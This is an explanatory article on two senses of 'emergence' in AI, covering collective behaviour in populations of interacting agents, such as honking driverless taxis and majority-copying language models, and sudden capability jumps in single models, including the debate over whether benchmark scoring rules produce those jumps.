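# Emergence in populations of interacting AI agents and capability jumps in single models

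## Two things that are both called emergence in AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), *emergence* has two meanings. It can mean a pattern of behaviour that arises when many automated agents interact and that none of them shows alone. One example is the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs took part. It can also mean an ability that a large AI model has and smaller models lack, such as adding three-digit numbers. People use both meanings in debates about the dangers of AI, often without saying which one they mean. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complains that confusion over the word has hampered discussion among journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress.

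### Models, scale and benchmarks

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word of a passage. Its programmers write a learning procedure, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. These numbers are the model's *parameters*, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct. Nobody programs in facts, rules of grammar, or the ability to translate or write code. Developers find out what a new model can do by testing it, and its abilities can surprise them.

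*Scale* is the size of the training effort. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, break it down into the amount of computation, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Computation is the number of elementary arithmetic operations used in training, which reaches 10²² and beyond for the models in their survey. The three quantities tend to grow together, but not always. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher, yet took a similar amount of computation to train. Whether one model is "larger" than another therefore depends on which quantity is compared, and Wei and colleagues mostly use computation.

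Scale is also no longer the only route to a better model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that improvements increasingly come from training after the initial stage and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A new release can therefore be much better than the last one without being much bigger. *Capability jump* is a useful wider term for any gain in a single model's abilities, from one scale or release to the next, that is clearly larger than the earlier trend.

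Researchers measure such gains with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Massive Multi-task Language Understanding, a benchmark that appears often in the literature, combines 57 tests in subjects such as mathematics, history and law. Interpreting a score on a multiple-choice benchmark requires knowing the score expected from guessing. If every question has four options, a model that scores 25% has done no better than chance. Bengio and colleagues note that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Benchmarks also normally test one model without other agents.

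### Agents and populations

An *agent* is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, applies the term to anything from a heating controller to a self-driving car. A language model becomes an agent when developers add software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, and act on what it finds. The definition has to be this wide because much of the evidence about interacting agents comes from trading and pricing programs far simpler than any language model.

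A *population* is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they exchange messages. Darius and colleagues distinguish direct interaction, where agents observe or communicate with each other, from indirect interaction, where one agent changes the surroundings and others react to the change.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave a clear example of the indirect kind. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before they go on. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars had to wait for a reply, which added to the congestion. The cars affected each other through the shared request queue and the road, without needing to communicate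 with each other. Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford University, observed that some taxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could have required moving particular cars first, which is hard for a company whose methods treat each car as independent.

The members of a population can also all be copies of the same model. Software is easy to copy, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. Agents form a population if they affect each other, as copies bidding in the same auction do. Copies that answer unrelated questions for different users are not a population.

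### Together or apart, larger or smaller

In the summer of 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot complained that Waymo's empty taxis were honking at each other, sometimes at four in the morning. KFSN's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) gives the company's explanation. To prevent low-speed collisions, the cars' software sounded the horn when another vehicle came too close, so Waymos manoeuvring in a crowded lot kept setting off each other's horns. GovTech's *Where are Waymo robotaxis honking at all hours of the night?* adds that the noise could last up to an hour and grew worse as more cars arrived.

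This is *population-level emergence*, a pattern in the behaviour of a population that depends on interaction and is not found in any agent tested alone. Here the emergent pattern is the hour of honking back and forth, which no car could have produced alone in an empty lot. Any one of these cars would honk at a human driver who reversed towards it, so a single honk is not emergent. An engineer who had thought about twenty such cars in one lot could still have worked out the result from the rule.

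For single models, Wei and colleagues define an *emergent ability* as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their cases is a benchmark called Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when its prompt included a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without a major change of either kind, and it scored above chance.

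The two findings rest on different comparisons. For the honking, the relevant test is to observe the same cars, running the same software, apart and then together. For Word in Context, the test is to give the same questions to a smaller and a larger model, each working alone, so that only scale changes. Evidence for one kind of emergence is therefore not evidence for the other. The taxis gained no new ability by being parked side by side, and PaLM's result did not depend on any other agent. The two kinds are harder to separate when a group of large models does something that a group of small ones does not. The cause may be the interaction, the larger models' abilities or some combination, and the observation alone is not enough to determine which.

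The two uses share a name partly because they share a source, the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Wei and colleagues trace their general definition to it: emergence occurs when a change in quantity produces a change in the quality of behaviour. That definition fits both the parking lot and PaLM, but the quantity is the number of cars in the first case and the amount of training in the second. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that most claims of emergence in language models have little to do with any technical sense of the word.

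Expert reports still use "emergent" in different senses. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' report defines "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly during a single model's training. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" to mean goals or capabilities that appear when separate systems combine, even if each system is innocuous on its own.

Tests can miss the two kinds of emergence for different reasons. An emergent ability can surprise a developer who tests small models and extrapolates the trend, but testing the large model by itself can reveal the ability if somebody thinks to look for it. CSET adds that such tests can confirm an ability but generally cannot rule one out. Even thorough testing of single agents can miss population-level emergence, because the pattern does not exist until the agents interact. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and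 test today's systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact, and they warn that errors acceptable in one agent may compound in a network of them.

### Systemic risk and structural risk

The term *systemic risk* comes from finance. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked for guidance on how to recognise it. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written by staff of three international financial bodies, the IMF, BIS and FSB, defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. The real economy is the production and purchase of ordinary goods and services. A fall in share prices is not systemic by itself, but it becomes systemic if it weakens banks so much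 that they cut back lending.

A run on the banks shows the mechanism. Some depositors fear that their bank will fail and withdraw their money. Depositors elsewhere cannot tell which other banks are sound, so they withdraw too, and banks that were healthy a week earlier run short of cash. At the height of the 2007–2009 crisis, panic left market participants unwilling to carry out even routine transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023). The underlying problem is that each institution weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to everyone else. The IMF, BIS and FSB therefore consider not only an institution's size but also how closely it is connected to others and whether anyone could replace its services. They also warn that a cluster of small institutions can matter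 as much as a large one if all of them get into distress at the same time.

This mechanism is not limited to money. More generally, systemic risk can mean the risk that trouble spreads through a connected system, such as a banking sector, power grid or road network, until the system stops working. The phrase has other uses in AI policy. The European Union's AI Act links it to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and society.

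That last usage comes close to what others call *structural risk*. In 2019, most writing on AI policy divided dangers into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division covers only the most immediate cause of harm. Technology also changes the situations in which people make decisions, and can push competent, well-meaning people towards dangerous choices.

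Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI becomes good enough at processing surveillance data to locate missiles and submarines that used to be safely hidden, a state that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. In this scenario no AI system malfunctions and nobody misuses one, and the war that follows need not involve autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer it as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

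Existing pressures can also shape the technology. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

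Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest distinguishing structural risk from other kinds by asking whether the level of risk would stay much the same if one person or system had behaved differently. The question works better for a level of risk than for a single event. In the Uber crash, an engineer who left the brake enabled might have saved the pedestrian's life, but the commercial pressure would have remained, and so would the chance of another dangerous shortcut. The crash was both an accident and a product of structure, as many other harms will be.

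Neither definition of risk mentions emergence, and the risks in the examples arise in different ways. A bank run arises from interaction among depositors, none of whom needs any unusual ability. The nuclear scenario starts from something a single system might become able to do, and it requires no population of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues believe researchers have neglected the dangers of interaction, while CSET worries that a hazardous ability could appear in one model too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Someone with limited time and money to spend on systemic and structural risk has to decide whether to give more attention to interactions between agents or to the abilities of the next model.

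## What emergence means in complexity science

Both uses of "emergence" in AI draw on an essay about physics, Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists knew the laws needed to explain it about 30 years before they did so. In Anderson's view, new properties appear at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes research as fundamental as the study of particles.

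Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has not settled on one definition of emergence. In *Emergence*, a review of work from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property that its parts lack. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for novelty. But novelty alone is too broad a definition. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack.

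### Weak and strong emergence

Chalmers distinguishes two concepts of emergence. A phenomenon is *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A phenomenon is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts but is unexpected given the principles that govern them.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a stricter definition of the weak kind. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating the system, applying the rules step by step.

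His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away across the grid. The rules and the starting pattern fix everything that follows, yet nobody knows a way to tell from them whether the pattern will grow forever except to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

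Strong emergence would be a far bigger discovery. It conflicts with physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. Bedau calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about 25 years old, as evidence that science needed it. The debate about AI agents and model abilities concerns only weak emergence. A computer executes a trading program or a language model one operation at a time, so someone with the code, the inputs and the random numbers could in principle replay a flash crash or a correct answer in full.

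A pattern can still meet one of the two definitions of weak emergence and not the other. Chalmers's definition depends on what an observer expects, while Bedau's depends on whether the pattern can be derived without a simulation, even if nobody knows how. San Francisco's honking taxis probably do not meet Bedau's definition, because the horn rule is simple enough to make a simulation unnecessary. They still show population-level emergence, which does not require the pattern to be hard to derive.

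Lacking a shortcut is also not enough to make a pattern interesting, since a program that prints patternless digits may lack one too. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore adds the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full list of details can capture them.

### A worked example: copying the majority

*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description of many parts with a few summary variables that still predict what the whole will do. Suppose 1,000 agents each back option A or option B, and neither option is better. From time to time an agent looks at what all the others back and chooses again. A full description of the group lists 1,000 choices, and the number of possible lists has 302 digits. The coarse-grained description is one number, the average opinion m, which is the number of agents backing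 A minus the number backing B, divided by the size of the group. If 550 agents back A and 450 back B, m is 0.1.

Physicists call a number like m an *order parameter*, because it measures how far the group is organised. It is 0 when the group splits evenly and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. A *control parameter* is a quantity that an experimenter can vary to see how the order parameter responds. Here it is the majority force β, which measures how strongly each agent follows the majority. An agent chooses A with probability

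P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. If β is 0, the agent tosses a coin. If β is very large, it almost always joins the majority.

The same formula describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest and β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave language models a list of other agents' opinions and asked them to choose. The formula also fit nine of the ten models they plotted, though β varied between models.

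Once every agent in a large group has chosen again, the new average opinion is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, which works out as tanh(βm). The group settles when the new average equals the old one:

m = tanh(βm)

The solutions depend on β:

| β | Chance that an agent chooses A when 55% back it | Average opinion m where the group settles | Share backing the winning option |
|---|---|---|---|
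| 0.8 | 54.0% | 0 | 50% (no winner) |
| 1.2 | 56.0% | about 0.66 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 57.4% | about 0.86 | 93% |

At β = 0.8, a 55% majority attracts only 54% of new choices, so the lead shrinks each time the agents choose until it disappears. At β = 1.2, the same majority attracts 56%, and the larger lead then attracts even more support. The growth slows because tanh flattens as its input rises, and the lead stops growing at 0.66.

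The change comes at exactly β = 1 because tanh(x) is almost equal to x when x is small, so a small lead m turns into a lead of about β times m. That lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. An even split still solves the equation when β is above 1, but the slightest lead for either option moves the group away from it.

Chance decides which option wins, since −0.66 and 0.66 are equally valid solutions. The settled group favors one option even though the rule is the same for both. Anderson called this *broken symmetry* and saw it as the general way large systems come to differ from their parts.

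The change at β = 1 is a *phase transition*, a switch between two kinds of collective behaviour as a control parameter crosses a threshold. The lead grows continuously from zero. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, derives that just above the threshold it is roughly the square root of 3(β − 1), so at β = 1.01 the group settles at a lead of about 0.17. The threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large group, as Anderson noted of phase transitions in matter. In a finite group, random fluctuations blur it. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group agrees completely and quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of its size, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Between 1 and that value, one option usually keeps a lead but some agents still dissent.

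The settled state of this textbook case is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because solving an equation gives the lead of 0.66 without any simulation. The case is still a standard example because the coarse-graining succeeds.

One number is enough there only because every agent responds to the same overall lead. Itkin tested what happens otherwise, using simulated agents whose responses he had fitted to those of real language models. When all the agents saw the same signal, the error of the one-number description fell tenfold for every hundredfold increase in population. When each community of agents saw its own version of the signal, adding agents did not reduce the error, and the description had to track the communities separately. This difference appeared in twelve of thirteen sets of responses, from models by five developers.

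### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues build their standard on coarse-graining. Any claim of emergence, they argue, needs at minimum a shorter description of the system that remains predictive. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without tracking a single molecule, so the properties of fluids qualify. Beyond that minimum, they hold that the word typically applies when at least some of five conditions are met:

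1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation allows a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compact internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system discovers a small set of elements, a kind of alphabet, with which it encodes regularities.
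5. Generalisation: what the system gains from one task also lets it solve different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In *knowledge-out* emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. For example, quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. *Knowledge-in* emergence occurs in systems that have absorbed a lot of structure from a complex environment, such as brains, economies and language models. Claims of emergence in these systems need more evidence, because the system may have learned the behaviour directly. If extensive training "programs" an ability into a network, they would hardly call that ability emergent.

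This is why they do not accept surprise as evidence of emergence. Whether an ability should surprise anyone depends on what the training text contained, which is very hard to know when there is so much of it. The more information language already holds about the world, the less emergence is needed to explain.

They also reject abruptness as a criterion, since emergence in fluids does not require it. Abruptness does not establish emergence either, because an ordinary program can fail until its author adds the last missing loop and then work at once. Researchers also dispute whether the jumps in benchmark scores are real or a product of the scoring. Even a real jump would differ from a phase transition, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both.

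Evidence from inside the network would persuade Krakauer and colleagues of emergence. They accept one case, from work in preparation by Guth and Ménard on image-processing networks. As such networks grow, their error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. At the peak, the statistical pattern of the network's weights also changed in kind, which suggests a real reorganisation. The evidence from OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, is weaker. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, but a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was little evidence that the network used it to choose moves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that small models acquired whole words abruptly during training, although their parameters changed smoothly. By the standard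 of Krakauer and colleagues, this abruptness would count as emergence only alongside a simpler description of what had changed inside the models.

### Single models and populations under the same standard

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that single networks already show genuine emergence. No single neuron in an image-recognition network can recognise a cat, because that ability is spread across the whole network. He adds that neural networks are nonlinear systems whose behaviour nobody can derive from their individual neurons. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered the result of training as much as choosing all new starting weights at random.

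The point about cats is too weak by itself, for the reason Chalmers gave about decks of cards. The sensitivity to starting weights is better evidence, but only for Bedau's kind of emergence. It suggests that the only way to find out how training will end is to run it, and it provides no shorter description of the result. A trained network may therefore pass Bedau's test and fail that of Krakauer and colleagues, while the majority-copying group does the reverse. Much of the disagreement over whether language models show "real" emergence arises because writers have different tests in mind.

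Populations of language-model agents are also knowledge-in systems, since every agent carries what it learned in training, but this does not rule out emergence. Krakauer and colleagues list flocks of birds and colonies of insects as examples of knowledge-in emergence, even though evolution shaped each animal. They ask researchers to identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale property it produces. In an insect colony, each insect leaves a chemical trace (the mechanism), and the colony as a whole finds and uses resources efficiently (the property).

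In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, the local mechanism is the curve that relates an agent's choice to the lead, the large-scale property is the lead itself, and the equation connects them. For a single model, the equivalent would be a few internal variables that predict when it can add or translate. Researchers know little about whether such variables exist, partly because an experimenter can question one agent thousands of times and count a group's answers, but cannot easily determine what one parameter among billions does.

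Training could still explain part of the result. Agents may copy majorities because the people who wrote their training text did. But general training on text does not aim at agreement within a group of 50 agents. If developers trained agents together and rewarded them for agreeing, the consensus would be engineered, and the case for calling it emergent would be much weaker.

Not every pattern in a population comes from the agents' behaviour. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its developers reported that it reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin tosses and got a correlation of −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working,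 so the correlation came from that calculation rather than from the households' decisions. Another pattern, the link between low unemployment and high inflation, depended on the agents' behaviour.

Populations can pass this test for emergence more easily than single models, but mainly when their agents respond to a shared signal and someone has checked that the pattern is not built in. Agents that respond mostly to their neighbours, as many would in a real network, may need a much more complicated description.

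### Whether the standard helps to forecast harm

One objection is that the standard is too strict for anticipating danger. A model that can find flaws in software is equally dangerous whether it uses a compact internal theory or millions of separate tricks. The evidence may also come too late, since researchers can look for the internal basis of an ability only in a network that already has it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for predicting which tasks a model will master just by growing and which require a reorganisation.

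In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) makes a related objection to another part of Krakauer and colleagues' argument. They reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. Kilov replies that people seldom think this way. In a 1980 experiment, participants read about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress from several directions, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 thought of using several weak rays from different directions without being told that the story was relevant. Kilov concludes that a large collection of narrow skills could amount to general intelligence. His objection doesn't address the five conditions, but if he is right, a system could become very capable without meeting the strictest form of the standard.

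Using the standard to decide which hazards in populations of agents deserve attention could mislead safety testers. A group with no simple coarse-grained description fails the standard, yet its behaviour is the hardest to predict. Wei and colleagues' looser definition of an emergent ability suits testers better in this respect because it doesn't require such a description.

Requiring a coarse-grained description is still useful where one exists, because a tester can use it to decide what to measure. Suppose a software update raises β from 0.9 to 1.2 in every agent of a large population. A single agent shown a 55% majority would join it 56% of the time instead of 54.5%, a difference that a tester could easily miss or dismiss in an ordinary test of one agent. But the population would go from an even split to 83% agreement on one option, and a tester who knew the equation could predict that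 before the agents interacted.

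## Abilities that appear suddenly as a single model grows

An equation can predict when a group of agents that copy each other will tip towards a majority, but nobody has a similar equation for a language model. The evidence that a single model's abilities can appear suddenly comes from test scores, starting with two measurements of the same models that seem to conflict.

Training a language model reduces a quantity called *loss*. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Average loss falls so regularly as models grow that developers can calculate it before training. Researchers call these regularities *scaling laws*.

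The other measurement, the score on a particular task, can rise suddenly as a model grows. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on Massive Multi-task Language Understanding (MMLU), where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

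These results are dated, since no leading model now has trouble with three-digit sums. The addition results also cannot show how steep the rise was, because the largest model tested was more than thirteen times the size of the next largest.

Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in the same year and named them emergent abilities. On a chart of scores against scale, such an ability appears as a curve that stays near the score for guessing and then climbs well above it. A later survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, puts their catalogue at 137 abilities. Some of the sizes at which abilities or useful techniques first appeared were:

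| Ability or technique | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Solving word problems by writing out the reasoning first | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding eight-digit numbers after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million |

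The last row is a reason not to read the others as fixed thresholds. Writing out the working began to help with eight-digit sums in a model thousands of times smaller than the GPT-3 model needed for five-digit sums without it. Wei and colleagues say that better data or training could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for many of these curves. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long, and the test awards a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

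| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors from the average answer, but the score only reaches 0.11. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error, and the score rises by 55 percentage points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model learned almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly mastered the task.

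A smooth scaling law can produce an ability that appears suddenly. Suppose that loss per token, L, falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as L = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−L), and the chance of getting all K tokens of an answer right is e^(−KL). This chance changes smoothly with N, but on the usual chart, which shows model size on a logarithmic axis, the curve lies flat and then rises steeply. It stays flat for longer when K is larger.

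A small test makes the flat part look even flatter, because a very weak ability can appear to be absent. A model in the first row of the table would get one answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored whole answers as right or wrong, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that need to be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers.

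Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their cases. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point if the model's most probable option is the right one. For the LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced an apparent jump in small image-processing networks. The networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but they seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when the score counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

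Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper concludes more cautiously that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it adds that it should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

For arithmetic, there is good evidence that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss improved even while scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't predict the scale at which scores will start to rise sharply. They also thought the lack of partial credit was an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. A smooth change in probabilities can flip a model's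 answer to one multiple-choice question, but for the average over thousands of questions to jump, many answers have to flip at about the same scale, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work by Schaeffer and colleagues did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and Berti and colleagues list several specific complaints. It is hard to call any curve smooth when it covers only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted a case as emergent only if the range of scores was more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, so they would not count as a case of emergence.

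Berti and colleagues are less convincing when they cite French-to-English translation as a jump under a continuous measure. The measure was BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that BLEU itself drops sharply when a model makes slightly more errors.

Their objection to token edit distance is better. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, so a model that answers 2,724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Partial credit helps show that a model is improving, but a person who needs the sum can't use an answer with one wrong token. Whole-answer scoring distorts the rate of learning, but it still shows fairly well when the model becomes useful.

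### Thresholds that remain under continuous measures

Several experiments since 2023 have found thresholds that remain under a continuous measure, which suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. The experiments differ in what they found and in how sudden it was.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, suspected that scores should be plotted against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each after roughly every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and math word problems in both languages, all three models did no better than guessing until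 their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. This was also true of 28 smaller models they trained from scratch on different amounts of text.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of examination questions with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The improvement still began at about the same loss. The Brier score fell somewhat before that threshold, but they argue that such a fall doesn't always mean that a model is getting better at the task.

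This is good evidence that the flat stretch is real. It is weaker evidence for a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance. Anyone who extrapolated from the flat part of such a curve would still fail to predict the rise, but the first models to improve would be only slightly better than chance.

The 2.2 threshold applies only to models with the same training text, the same division into tokens and the same design. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues which shows that models with similar loss can differ in ability. Elhady's team continued to train Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, in Basque. One version saw only Basque text, while the other also saw 20% English. The two ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text. Yet the version with some English gained eight percentage points on Basque tests between training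 steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never improved sharply. The Basque-only version had quickly lost most of its ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and its loss on Basque text did not reveal this.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, questioned the assumption behind nearly every scaling curve that one training run represents all models of its size. A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices in training, including the initial parameters and the order of the data. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

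At many sizes, models trained with different seeds split into two clusters. Some had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few fell in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seeds. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

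There was also a real threshold, but it came at a smaller model size than the jump in the most common result. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the layer was. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models reached three layers, though most runs at that size still failed.

Repeating this with large models would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two small Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final parts of each model to random values and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or higher. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at least about 25%.

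These numbers need careful interpretation because guessing alone would score 25%. The clusters differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer with one of the permitted options. That is a real difference between models, but not a difference in knowledge of law or history. The addition experiment is a clearer demonstration, but it doesn't show how often full-sized models behave like this.

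*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) comes closest to explaining why a threshold should exist. Gu, Lyu and colleagues invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with a date and place of birth, a university, a field of study and an employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on each mixture. Models below a certain size remembered almost none of the biographies, but as size increased past that point, the share they remembered rose quickly to more than 60%.

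The share of biographies in the mixture had a threshold too. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the text, and began to improve steadily once they passed 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the model still had not memorized the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times.

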